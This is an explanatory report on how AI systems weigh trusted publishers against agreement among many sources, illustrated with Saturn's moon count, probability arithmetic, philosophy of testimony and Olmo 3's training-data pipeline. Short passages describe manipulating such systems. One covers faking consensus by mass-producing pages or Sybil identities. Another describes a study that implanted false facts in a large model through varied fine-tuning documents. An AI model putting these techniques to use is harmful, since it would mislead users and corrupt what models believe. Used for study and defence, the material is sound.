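# Trusted Publishers or Many Independent Sources: How AI Systems Decide What to Believe, and How Each Approach Fails

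## What the two approaches are and where AI systems use them

AI systems that answer factual questions, such as ChatGPT, take most of what they state about the world from text that people wrote. Much of that text comes from the web, where a good deal is wrong or out of date. Developers therefore have to decide, deliberately or by default, which text their systems will rely on. One approach is to choose a few publishers in advance and accept what they publish. A publisher here is any person or organization that puts text on the web, whether a newspaper, an agency or a blogger. The other approach is to look at many sources and accept a claim to the degree that they agree on it.

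Suppose an AI system relies only on the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to find out how many moons Saturn has. DLR's *Saturn's moons and rings*, last updated on 27 October 2026, gives 293, so the system accepts that number.

Now suppose that the system compares ten other web pages. Four give 274: NASA's *Saturn Moons*, Space.com's *Saturn's moons*, Urban Astronomer's *How many moons does Saturn have?* and Smithsonian magazine's *Astronomers Discover 128 New Moons Orbiting Saturn*. EarthSky's *More moons for Jupiter and Saturn! New totals here* (2026) and Space Daily's *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons* (2026) give 285. NASA's *Saturn Moons Facts* gives 146, Stimac and Bowie's *How Many Moons Does Saturn Have?* gives 145, PBS's *Saturn unseats Jupiter as planet with the most moons* gives 82, and Cool Cosmos' *How many moons does Saturn have?*, hosted at Caltech, gives 62. The most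 common answer is 274, which was 19 too low by October 2026.

Trusting one publisher appears to work better here only because that publisher was DLR. NASA is at least as obvious a choice, and a system that relied on NASA would have answered 274 or 146, depending on the page.

Most of these numbers were correct once. The International Astronomical Union recognises new moons through its Minor Planet Center, which collects measurements of small bodies. According to Space Daily, 128 additions in March 2025 raised the total from 146 to 274, and 11 more in March 2026 raised it to 285. Another eight followed by the end of June. None of the ten pages includes all of these additions. Space Daily's article, published in August 2026, warns that online reference pages lag behind the catalogue, but its own total omits the latest eight moons.

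### Why neither approach exists in pure form

This report calls the two approaches centralised trust and distributed verification. Centralised trust means accepting a claim because it comes from one of a few publishers chosen in advance. Distributed verification means accepting a claim to the degree that many sources, ideally independent, agree on it.

Sources are independent if they have different origins and their errors do not arise from a common cause. The origin of a report is the observation, document or person its claim ultimately comes from. The four pages with 274 are not independent, because they all trace back to the announcement of March 2025. Corroboration is the support a claim gains when another source confirms it, and a second page that repeats the announcement adds very little.

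Centralised trust usually takes the form of a fixed, approved list of publishers or documents that a system may draw from, or that its builders tell it to prefer. To justify including DLR, for example, a builder might point to its track record, meaning how often its earlier claims were later confirmed. But other sources have to confirm those claims, so the builder is relying on agreement between sources. A builder who says instead that astronomers generally respect the agency is also relying on agreement, in this case among astronomers.

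DLR's total, the most centralised fact in the example, also depends on a good deal of checking. It comes from the Minor Planet Center's catalogue, and before the Center accepts a new moon, it checks that the detections do not belong to an object already listed there. Astronomers then calculate whether an orbit around Saturn fits the observations better than an orbit around the Sun. For the 128 moons of 2025, according to Space Daily, the team surveyed the sky around Saturn repeatedly between 2019 and 2021 and again for three consecutive months in 2023, because a single faint point of light cannot establish an orbit.

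Distributed verification has the opposite problem, because someone must decide what counts as a source before counting them. Two of the ten pages are from NASA, and they give different totals. Counting each page separately gives NASA two conflicting votes, while counting each publisher once requires someone to choose between its pages. Urban Astronomer has several dated updates on a single page, with 274 in the newest and 145 further down. The page by Stimac and Bowie says it was updated "in conjunction with AI technology" and then checked by an editor, so it is unclear who or what supplied the number. Cool Cosmos refers readers to NASA for the latest count, so it hardly presents itself as a rival authority.

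A related decision is how to treat a page that passes on someone else's claim. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how AI research agents handle the history of a claim, separates first-hand testimony from relayed reports. It singles out the error of treating a relayed report as first-hand testimony, which gives the claim more weight than its history supports. A program that cannot tell the two apart could count ten witnesses when nine of the ten pages only repeat the tenth. Any rule for telling them apart will favour some publishers over others, and someone has to write that rule before the counting starts.

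### How a model learns, and what retrieval adds

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It learns to do this from a training corpus, the collection of text it learns from before anyone uses it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the main stage of training, pre-training, as having the model predict the next word in a huge range of text sequences. This stage covers trillions of words and can occupy a supercomputer for months. A later stage, post-training, makes the model safer and more usable.

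Each step of pre-training is simple. The model computes its probabilities for the next token, the training program compares them with the token that actually follows, and it then adjusts the model's parameters, which are typically billions of numbers, so that the actual token would have been slightly more probable. If the corpus consists of several collections of text $s$, and the builders give each collection a weight $w_s$, training as a whole tries to make this quantity small:

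$$L(\theta) = -\sum_s w_s \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim s} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $x$ is a document from collection $s$, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the token at position $t$ given all the tokens before it. The publisher of a document enters the formula only through $w_s$, which sets how strongly the document affects the parameters. A sentence about Saturn from a space agency and one from a blogger adjust the same parameters, and the procedure does not record where either sentence came from.

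This is why a model's memory usually keeps no record of who said what. If the corpus has many pages with 82 and fewer with 274, the model assigns some probability to each but can't look up which pages were responsible. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases". Text that names its own source ("according to NASA") is a partial exception, because the model can learn the name along with the claim, as it learns any other words that tend to occur together. Without special training, a model that has to name its sources from memory generates references as it does any other text, by computing what is likely to come next. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such references as unreliable.

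Builders can restore the link between a model's facts and their sources, but this takes extra work. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every training document a unique identifier and trains the model to supply an identifier with its answer. With real documents, identifiers alone have limited effect. Huang and colleagues explain that a model can learn to copy a title after a passage it has memorised word for word, but it rarely learns to connect the title with a fact that it must paraphrase or assemble from several places. They therefore generate extra training text that restates the facts in many forms and teaches the model to link documents to facts and facts to documents.

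The more common remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents when someone asks a question so that the model can base its answer on them. The system turns the question into one or more searches, gets a ranked list of results, opens some of them, and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. Those pages come with addresses and often dates, so the model has access to the information that was lost in training.

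Retrieval does not guarantee that a citation identifies where an answer came from. Huang and colleagues distinguish systems that read documents before writing from systems that write first and then look for matching documents. In a system that writes first, the model wrote the sentence from memory, even if the cited page supports it. They also note that search results can be volatile and that fetched pages can conflict with what the model learned in training.

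An AI system's training data and search results can come from different publishers. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect web pages for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function. A newspaper that opts out of GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot can still appear in ChatGPT's search results, even though GPTBot no longer collects its pages for future models.

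### Four points at which trust is set

A builder, or the system itself, favors some publishers over others at four points: when choosing and weighting the corpus, when ranking search results, when selecting pages to read, and when resolving conflicts between sources as the model writes.

Developers first select sources when they assemble the training corpus, which few users ever see. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources: public internet text, material from partner organisations, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds synthetic data. Openly documented models are a better source for actual proportions. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the contents of a late training stage of the language model of that name, for which the builders drew 100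 billion tokens from a much larger pool. They took 4.99 billion of the 5.21 billion tokens available, about 96 per cent, from a set of web pages heavy in science and engineering. They took 22.4 billion of 1.32 trillion tokens, under 2 per cent, from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The general web pages still made up more of the mix (22.5 per cent against 5.0), but a token from the science pages was more than fifty times as likely to be included. Neither set is a list of trusted publishers, but the selection still affects publishers, presumably helping a site full of physics notes and hurting a local newspaper.

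When an AI system searches the web, the search engine may rank all pages from certain publishers, such as government agencies, higher, which is centralised trust. It may also raise pages that many other sites link to, which is closer to a vote. Most rankings probably mix the two with other signals, such as the date. For the Saturn question, a ranking that favoured recent pages would put EarthSky well above PBS, whose total dates from 2019, while one that favoured NASA's site would put its figures, 274 and 146, first. Commercial agreements can also affect ranking. OpenAI says that it may use content from its publishing partners to train ChatGPT to get better at surfacing relevant publisher content.

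A system then opens only some of the results. If it picks three of the ten Saturn pages at random, 56 of the 120 possible selections leave out both pages with 285, so nearly half the time the model never receives the best available number. None of the ten pages has 293, so no method of weighing them could have produced it. An approved list acts most directly at this stage. It can keep a bad page away from the model, but it can also exclude the only page that is up to date.

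The model must then deal with disagreements among the pages it has read, some of which disappear on a careful reading. *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances*, a list kept by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has 460 officially recognised moons in the solar system, while NASA's overview of moons gives 461 as of October 2026. Counting sources would not settle the matter, because each figure has one. But the laboratory's list includes Pluto's moons and leaves out Earth's, and adding our Moon makes the totals match. Dates explain most of the differences among the Saturn pages. In date order, most of their totals form a single rising series (62 plus 20 is 82, 146 plus 128 is 274, 274 plus 11 is 285), so a model that checks dates can report how the total grew instead of the six-way dispute it would find by counting sources.

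This kind of reading requires the model to track which claim came from which page. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, *Astute RAG*, that does this explicitly. It keeps the retrieved passages distinguishable from the model's own account, groups compatible claims, and resolves the remaining conflicts with the sources still visible. The model's own account needs a label because it is effectively another source. It may reflect thousands of pages or a handful, and asking the model won't reveal which. Visible sources let the model, or a person checking it, see whether two claims have different dates or the same origin, though they don't make any of the pages reliable.

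### Wikipedia as a mixed system

Wikipedia combines the two approaches under rules that its editors debate in public. Editing is distributed, since almost anyone may change an article and other volunteers can correct or remove the change. But editors may not add facts on their own authority. The rules on verifiability and original research require statements to rest on published sources, so an astronomer who had just found a moon of Saturn could not add it until the discovery was published. Since 2006, editors have marked unsupported statements with the tag "citation needed".

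The rules also favour a limited class of publications. A topic generally earns its own article only if reliable secondary sources, independent of the topic, have given it significant coverage. Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a list that sorts frequently discussed publications into categories of reliability, starting with "generally reliable". The list resembles an approved list, but a highly rated publication must still meet the ordinary rules, and a low rating does not amount to a ban. Editors set the ratings through open discussion, so a crowd chooses the authorities it must defer to. They can correct a bad rating without anyone's permission, but groups that organise their editing can also exploit the process. The results matter outside Wikipedia because, as Huang and colleagues note, it is a common source of pre-training text.

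### Two questions to ask of any design

Nearly every system in this report mixes the two approaches, so asking how a design fails is more useful than classifying it as one or the other.

In the Saturn example, the trusted source, NASA, failed mildly by being late. A system that read only the page with 274 would have repeated the number with no sign that anything was wrong. A system that also read EarthSky would at least have had a conflict to investigate, provided that its rules counted a smaller publisher's figure as a reason to doubt a space agency's.

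False consensus is apparent agreement among sources that share one origin or one author. The four pages with 274 repeated a single announcement in good faith, so a mistake in the announcement would have appeared on all four. False consensus can also be deliberate. Someone could have made an invented number the most common answer by getting just five pages into the set the system compared, and one person can write five pages in an afternoon.

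## When agreement between sources is evidence

When five astronomers separately observe the same moon, their reports make each other considerably more credible, but five pages that one person writes in an afternoon are no stronger evidence than one of them. We can calculate the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

### What each further source adds

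Take a claim $H$ that is either true or false, and state its probability as odds: the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3. When a source asserts the claim (call this evidence $E$), the odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the source would assert the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose now that several sources are independent in the sense that, once we fix whether the claim is true, what one source asserts has no bearing on what another asserts. Their probabilities then multiply, and so do their likelihood ratios:

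$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

A source that is right 95 per cent of the time asserts a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05, so its assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19. A source that is right 70 per cent of the time multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. But four such sources, if they are independent and all assert the claim, together multiply the odds by about 29.6. Starting from even odds, the single 95 per cent source raises the claim's probability to 95 per cent, while the four weaker sources raise it to 96.7 per cent.

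If all four pages copy one origin, the multiplier is 2.33 and the claim's probability is 70 per cent, the same as with one page.

The same arithmetic applies when a trusted publisher and a crowd disagree. If the 95 per cent source asserts the claim and three independent 70 per cent sources deny it, the publisher is still more likely to be right, at about 60 per cent. With a fourth dissenter, its chance of being right drops to 39 per cent. Whether one good source beats many poor ones therefore depends on how good the sources are, how many there are and, above all, how independent they are.

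The starting odds matter as much as the sources do. If a claim had only a 1 per cent chance of being true, the excellent source raises the probability to 16 per cent, and the four mediocre ones together raise it to 23 per cent. "Right 95 per cent of the time" is also a simplification, because a source can be better at avoiding false claims than at reporting true ones. For example, if a cautious agency announces 40 per cent of true discoveries and 1 per cent of false ones, its announcements have a likelihood ratio of 40.

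Independent agreement is even stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, such as how many moons Saturn has, because sources that err separately will rarely give the same wrong number. Suppose a source is right 70 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong numbers, at 3 per cent each. Its report of a particular number then multiplies the odds that the number is correct by about 23 instead of 2.33. But real errors seldom spread evenly, as the four pages with the outdated total of 274 moons show.

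### Majority voting

A system can also skip the multiplication and take the answer most sources give. The classic defence is a theorem about juries that goes back to Condorcet in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of voting for the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows (Dietrich and List, 2004, *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*).

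If three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. That is the probability that all three are right (0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (0.441). With five jurors the figure rises to 84 per cent, and it takes about 15 to reach 95 per cent.

It took 15 sources to reach 95 per cent, while four unanimous sources were enough above, because the two figures measure different things. The 95 per cent is the chance, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right, averaged over landslides and narrow wins. The 96.7 per cent is the chance that four sources are right once they have all agreed, which four independent 70 per cent sources do only about a quarter of the time. Under the same assumptions, the strength of a result depends only on the margin, so a vote of eight to seven is no stronger evidence than a single source,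 and 52 to 48 is exactly as strong as four to nil. A system that reports the majority answer without the margin therefore discards most of the information in the votes.

The theorem also implies that when each source is more likely to be wrong than right, adding sources makes the majority less reliable. If each source is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 sources is wrong 95 per cent of the time. Sources can easily be this unreliable on a question whose answer has recently changed, since most web pages will predate the change.

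But the weakest assumption is independence. Statisticians have a convenient formula for what correlation costs. Let $n$ sources each make errors with the same variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The variance of their average is then $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent sources, so the group does the work of a smaller number of independent ones:

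$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For 100 sources with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten sources with the same correlation count as 2.7, so the other ninety together add little more than half a source. A million would still count as only 3.3, because the formula can never exceed $1/\rho$.

The formula gives the variance of an average, such as the mean of several thermometer readings, and is only a rough guide to majority voting. Whether a majority is right also depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a very large group of sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, all copy one origin on a random 30 per cent of questions and work independently on the rest. The correlation between them is 0.3, and the majority is right 91 per cent of the time. If instead they all read a single document that supports the right answer 81 per cent of the time, and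 each reads it correctly 82 per cent of the time, their individual accuracy and correlation are about the same as before, but the majority is right at most 81 per cent of the time.

### When everyone reads the same evidence

Dietrich and List analyse the single-document case. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect views the crime scene from a different angle, so every new juror adds new evidence. In a real courtroom, all the jurors hear the same witnesses, and the truth affects their votes only through that shared evidence.

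Shared evidence breaks independence even if the jurors never speak to each other. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The outsider will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. In Condorcet's model, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

Dietrich and List assume that each body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, the one a perfectly competent observer would give without knowing the truth, and that each juror has a better than even chance of matching it. They prove that, as the jury grows, the chance that the majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches certainty. The chance that the majority matches the truth approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors makes the majority less likely to misread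 the evidence, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

Suppose the evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time, each juror interprets it correctly 70 per cent of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. By Dietrich and List's formula, one vote for "guilty" makes guilt 66 per cent probable. Four unanimous votes make it 87 per cent probable and ten make it just under 90, but more votes cannot raise it above 90. If conviction requires 95 per cent, no jury can convict, and Dietrich and List point out that this would hold even for a unanimous jury of ten million.

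In earlier models of dependent voting, jurors could follow opinion leaders or belong to schools of thought. As long as the correlations were not too high, the majority still became almost certain to be correct as the jury grew, only more slowly. But when jurors share the same evidence, adding more of them can raise the majority's reliability only up to a ceiling. News coverage of a single agency report is surely closer to this courtroom case than to Condorcet's jury, whose members judge independently. Readers can establish what the report means from a hundred careful articles, but not whether the agency measured correctly.

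### Followers who repeat an expert

Jurors at least interpret the evidence for themselves, whereas many pages only repeat what is on another page. Philosophers disagree about whether such repetition adds any evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Counting the other experts on each side can mislead, because some may have simply adopted another expert's opinion. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's word. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a second, third and fourth person doesn't make it more credible if they all accepted it uncritically.

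The proof takes one line of probability. Let $X$ stand for the first expert's belief in the claim and $Y$ for the second's. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first factor is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone. If the second expert is a blind follower, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, so the second opinion adds nothing. A follower who adopts the first expert's opinion only 80 or 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same for the expert's true beliefs as for the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first expert is right than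 when the first expert is wrong.

A second person can meet this condition in two ways. They may not rely on the first person at all, like another eyewitness or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or they may start from the first person's reasons, look for flaws in them and end up convinced. The second person does not have to be fully independent. If an editor who witnessed none of the events passes every true report from a news agency but catches half of the false ones, the editor's decision to print a report doubles the odds that it is true.

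A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman argues, for example, that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we should presume sources are independent unless we have evidence against it, which would let a layperson decide by counting the people on each side. Goldman rejects that default because people in the same field commonly take their views from the same third person, even when they don't influence each other.

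Errors can have a common cause even when no source has copied another. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference may partly reflect which drugs the companies chose to test. But it would be risky to count ten favourable company studies as ten separate confirmations just because each had its own patients.

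### What a follower's choice can add

Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who agree. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language overview of the debate, explains his objection with his example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record repeat the forecast. They couldn't predict the weather themselves, but they may be good judges of forecasters, and their trust is a reason for a newcomer to trust the forecast more. Coady calls this ability to judge experts meta-expertise.

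He has a point, and Goldman's formula can accommodate it if we are unsure how good the forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90 per cent of the time, or useless, and right 50 per cent of the time. To a newcomer, the forecast has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that a neighbour follows good forecasters 80 per cent of the time and useless ones 20 per cent of the time. If the neighbour repeats the forecast, the forecaster is probably good, and the chance that the forecast is right rises to 82 per cent. The neighbour knows nothing about the weather but is still more likely to follow a true forecast than a false one, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters. If a second neighbour, who judges forecasters independently and equally well, also repeats the forecast, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. More neighbours can't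 raise it above 90 per cent, because they can only establish that the forecaster is good.

In his 2012 book *What to Believe Now*, Coady applies the idea to climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the claim that humans are warming the planet, they are well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on. Alexandra (2014), reviewing the book, finds this persuasive but objects when Coady extends it to rumours. Coady argues that people tend not to pass on what they find implausible, so many people must have found a widespread rumour plausible. Alexandra replies that people can find a story plausible because it fits other false beliefs they share, as with the blood libel against Jews in medieval Europe. Research on workplace rumours has found that they tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. Alexandra attributes this to workplace conditions: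 the staff have a stake in the truth, several of them know relevant facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Few of these conditions hold among strangers who repost a story online.

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey rejected the principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) presents Lackey's argument through the case of a student who cheats in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, Beth and Chad have another, and Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey argues that if Chad checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement adds some evidence. If he copied blindly, it adds none, but then he was being irrational and was never as good a source as Beth. Lackey concludes that this irrationality explains why blind copies add nothing, so no principle about dependence is needed.

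Barnett's reply is a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, using a method that is right 90 per cent of the time. Millions of other people all use a different method, based on the chicken's strut, which is equally reliable. Nobody misapplies either method. Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should regard the two answers as equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with each other whatever the chicken's sex. Lackey's distinction between careful and blind reliance doesn't help here, since the millions are as careful as Dawn.

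Barnett concludes that the value of agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it. If Beth's answer lets us predict Chad's with certainty, Chad's adds no evidence. This test also applies to Lackey's cases. When Chad looks for mistakes and sometimes finds them, we can't be sure he will agree, so his agreement is informative. When we already know that he has judged Beth reliable and will copy her, his judgement is a reason to trust her, but his copying adds nothing. We would have just as much reason to believe Beth if Chad missed the exam because he was sick.

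Unpredictability alone doesn't make an opinion useful, however. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on one to five and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he will still be right more often than not if Beth is good enough. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Barnett also describes a student who asks three friends and adopts the majority answer. If the friends are independent and each right 70 per cent of the time, the student is right 78 per cent of the time and is the best single person to ask. But the student's answer adds nothing once we have the friends' answers. The same is true of a web page that summarises three others, so a system that reads all four pages should count only three sources.

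### Counting sources when identities are cheap

So far we have assumed that Beth and Chad are two people, but even that is hard to establish on a computer network. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studies peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. These systems often give the same task to several machines so that one dishonest machine can do little harm. This protection fails if one machine can pose as several by forging identities, which Douceur calls a Sybil attack.

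If 15 independent sources are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 95 per cent of the time. Adding six invented sources that all assert the falsehood lowers that to 52 per cent.

Douceur asks whether a participant could tell real identities from forged ones without a trusted authority. One idea is to give each identity a task that uses a scarce resource, such as computing time, storage or bandwidth. For example, a computational puzzle may take a long time to solve but almost none to check, so a single machine shouldn't be able to solve many at once. Douceur proves that an attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 500 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest one to pass. Douceur also proves that, unless everyone takes the test at the same time, the attacker can reuse one machine to pass under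 any number of names, one after another.

A system can also let accepted participants vouch for newcomers. But attackers who control as many accepted identities as a newcomer needs to vouch for it can admit as many forgeries as they like. Forgeries can also get in when everyone vouching is honest, if they test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest participants and a newcomer needs 50 of them to vouch for it, one weak machine can pass the tests of 20 separate groups of 50 under 20 names. A system designed to survive 20 per cent dishonest identities would then survive only 1 per cent dishonest machines.

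Without an authority, identities would be trustworthy only if all participants had nearly equal resources, all of them validated every identity at the same time, and accepting an identity required more participants to vouch for it than there were faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic on a large scale. Systems that appear to manage without an authority often rely on one indirectly. For example, one storage network identified its machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation of those addresses.

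Douceur's proofs concern machines on a network, so they apply to publishers on the web only by analogy, though the analogy seems close. A program that counts web pages can read domain names and bylines but can't identify the people behind them. A domain costs money, but an organisation with a hundred times a blogger's budget can buy a hundred times as many, and a group of sites can vouch for one another by linking to each other. If anything, fake independence is harder to prevent on the web, because nobody tests all the sites at the same time.

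Distributed verification therefore needs a trusted way to tell sources apart, such as a registry of owners, a platform that checks identity documents or an editor who knows the field. This requires less centralised trust than accepting a publisher's claims, because the registry only has to establish that two publishers are different, not check their claims about how many moons Saturn has. But even a perfect registry would only confirm that Beth and Chad are two people. It would not reveal that Chad copied. To detect that, a system needs the history of the claim or an algorithm that infers copying from patterns in what the sources publish.

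### When many systems rely on one publisher

Centralised trust has no votes to forge, but it concentrates errors. Imagine ten AI systems that each take their answers from a publisher that is right 95 per cent of the time. If they use ten different publishers whose errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one system gets a given question wrong, but only about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten do. If they all use the same publisher, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten get it wrong, and otherwise none do. In both cases, the average user gets a wrong answer one time in twenty.

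When a user gets a wrong yes-or-no answer and asks a second system, that system will contradict the first 95 per cent of the time if the two rely on separate publishers, but never if they share one. With a shared publisher, the second system is a blind follower in Goldman's sense, and its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. The user is unlikely to know this and may well become more confident in the error.

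Builders may not know how much their systems have in common either. Douceur warns that a system which relies on an authority without acknowledging it can be undone by a change that seems unrelated. The storage network's protection, for example, depended on central control of internet addresses, which a proposed privacy feature would have weakened. Two AI systems with different approved lists may both depend on one agency's catalogue if every publisher on both lists copies from it. A mistake in that catalogue, or an unannounced change in what it counts, would then reach the users of both systems.

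The quality of the publishers matters as well as their variety. If the only alternatives to the 95 per cent publisher are right 70 per cent of the time, spreading ten systems across them would make it very unlikely that all ten fail together, but would raise the share of wrong answers from 5 to 30 per cent. Someone who asks only one system would therefore be better off with the shared publisher, while someone who compares all ten would gain from the variety, since the majority answer from independent 70 per cent sources can still be reliable.

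## How training gives some publishers more weight

When an AI system answers from a web search, a user can usually see which publishers it relied on. Training also favours some publishers, but through a series of filters and weights that rarely include a publisher's name. Few developers describe these steps in detail. *Olmo 3* is an exception and gives document counts for most of them.

### From web crawl to training mix

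Olmo 3's builders began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, none newer than December 2024. They discarded pages from sites on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were very short, very long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. These filters removed about 85 per cent of the documents. Only the blocklist filtered pages by address. For a separate collection of academic PDFs, the builders started their crawler at academic sites and paper repositories. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, so a paywalled paper could be included only if a free copy existed elsewhere.

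Next the builders removed exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the remaining web documents. They then removed near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites under different headers, and long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents. The procedure partly applies Goldman's rule that blind followers add no evidence, since a hundred reprints of one agency story now count about once, though each paraphrase can still count separately. Because the builders kept the most recently crawled version of each near-copy, the surviving text may come from a site that reprinted the story rather than the publisher that wrote it.

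A program then sorted the pages into 24 topics, and a quality classifier, a small model that scores text, divided each topic into 20 tiers. To decide how much of each collection and topic to use, the builders trained many tiny models on different mixtures and tested each one on a set of tasks. They fitted a formula to the results and chose the mixture with the best predicted score, which greatly increased the share of science, maths and software pages. A collection's weight therefore depended on how much it improved test results, not directly on whether its publishers' claims were later confirmed.

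Finally, the builders repeated the web pages with the highest quality scores. In one example, they drop the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and include the top 5 per cent seven times. The table shows the resulting mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Its last column shows the tokens used divided by the tokens available.

| Collection | Available (billion tokens) | Used (billion tokens) | Share of mix | Average copies |
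|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX formulas | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Wikipedia gets no extra weight at this stage, but the 100-billion-token stage that follows includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another language model wrote from Wikipedia passages. That is more than Wikipedia contributes to the main mix.

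The main mix includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. That copy and the web pages are both too old to include Saturn's total of 274 moons, regardless of how the builders weighted them.

### What repetition does to a sentence

Suppose five ordinary pages say that Saturn has 146 moons and one page in the top tier says 274, all in otherwise identical words. If each page appears once, the model sees 274 in one case out of six. Training pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so it would learn to give 274 a probability of about 17 per cent. If the top page appears seven times, the result is

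$$p(274) = \frac{7 \times 1}{7 \times 1 + 1 \times 5} = \frac{7}{12} \approx 58\%$$

The odds of 274 against 146 rise from 1:5 to 7:5. Repetition multiplies these odds by seven, just as six more pages with the same sentence would, even though all seven copies come from one source.

Giving a better source extra weight is reasonable in itself, but the developers of Olmo 3 chose seven as the maximum factor based on experiments on model performance, not on any estimate of reliability.

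In real training, the benefit of repeating a document falls quickly after a handful of copies, and variety also matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it (training a finished model further on new text). They used 40,000 generated documents for each fact, in forms such as news articles and textbooks. The model applied the facts in related tasks, and the variety of the documents was a major reason. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well. Seven different articles would therefore probably change a model more than seven copies of one.

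### What quality classifiers reward

Builders use a classifier's quality score to decide which pages to repeat and which to drop. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text used to train the classifier were chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and explanations from a question-and-answer collection. Pages that resemble these examples score well, so a clear and confident page can score well even if it is wrong.

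This problem predates Olmo 3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues applied the filter used to select training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate a newspaper as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. Its ratings did not correspond to factuality or literary acclaim.

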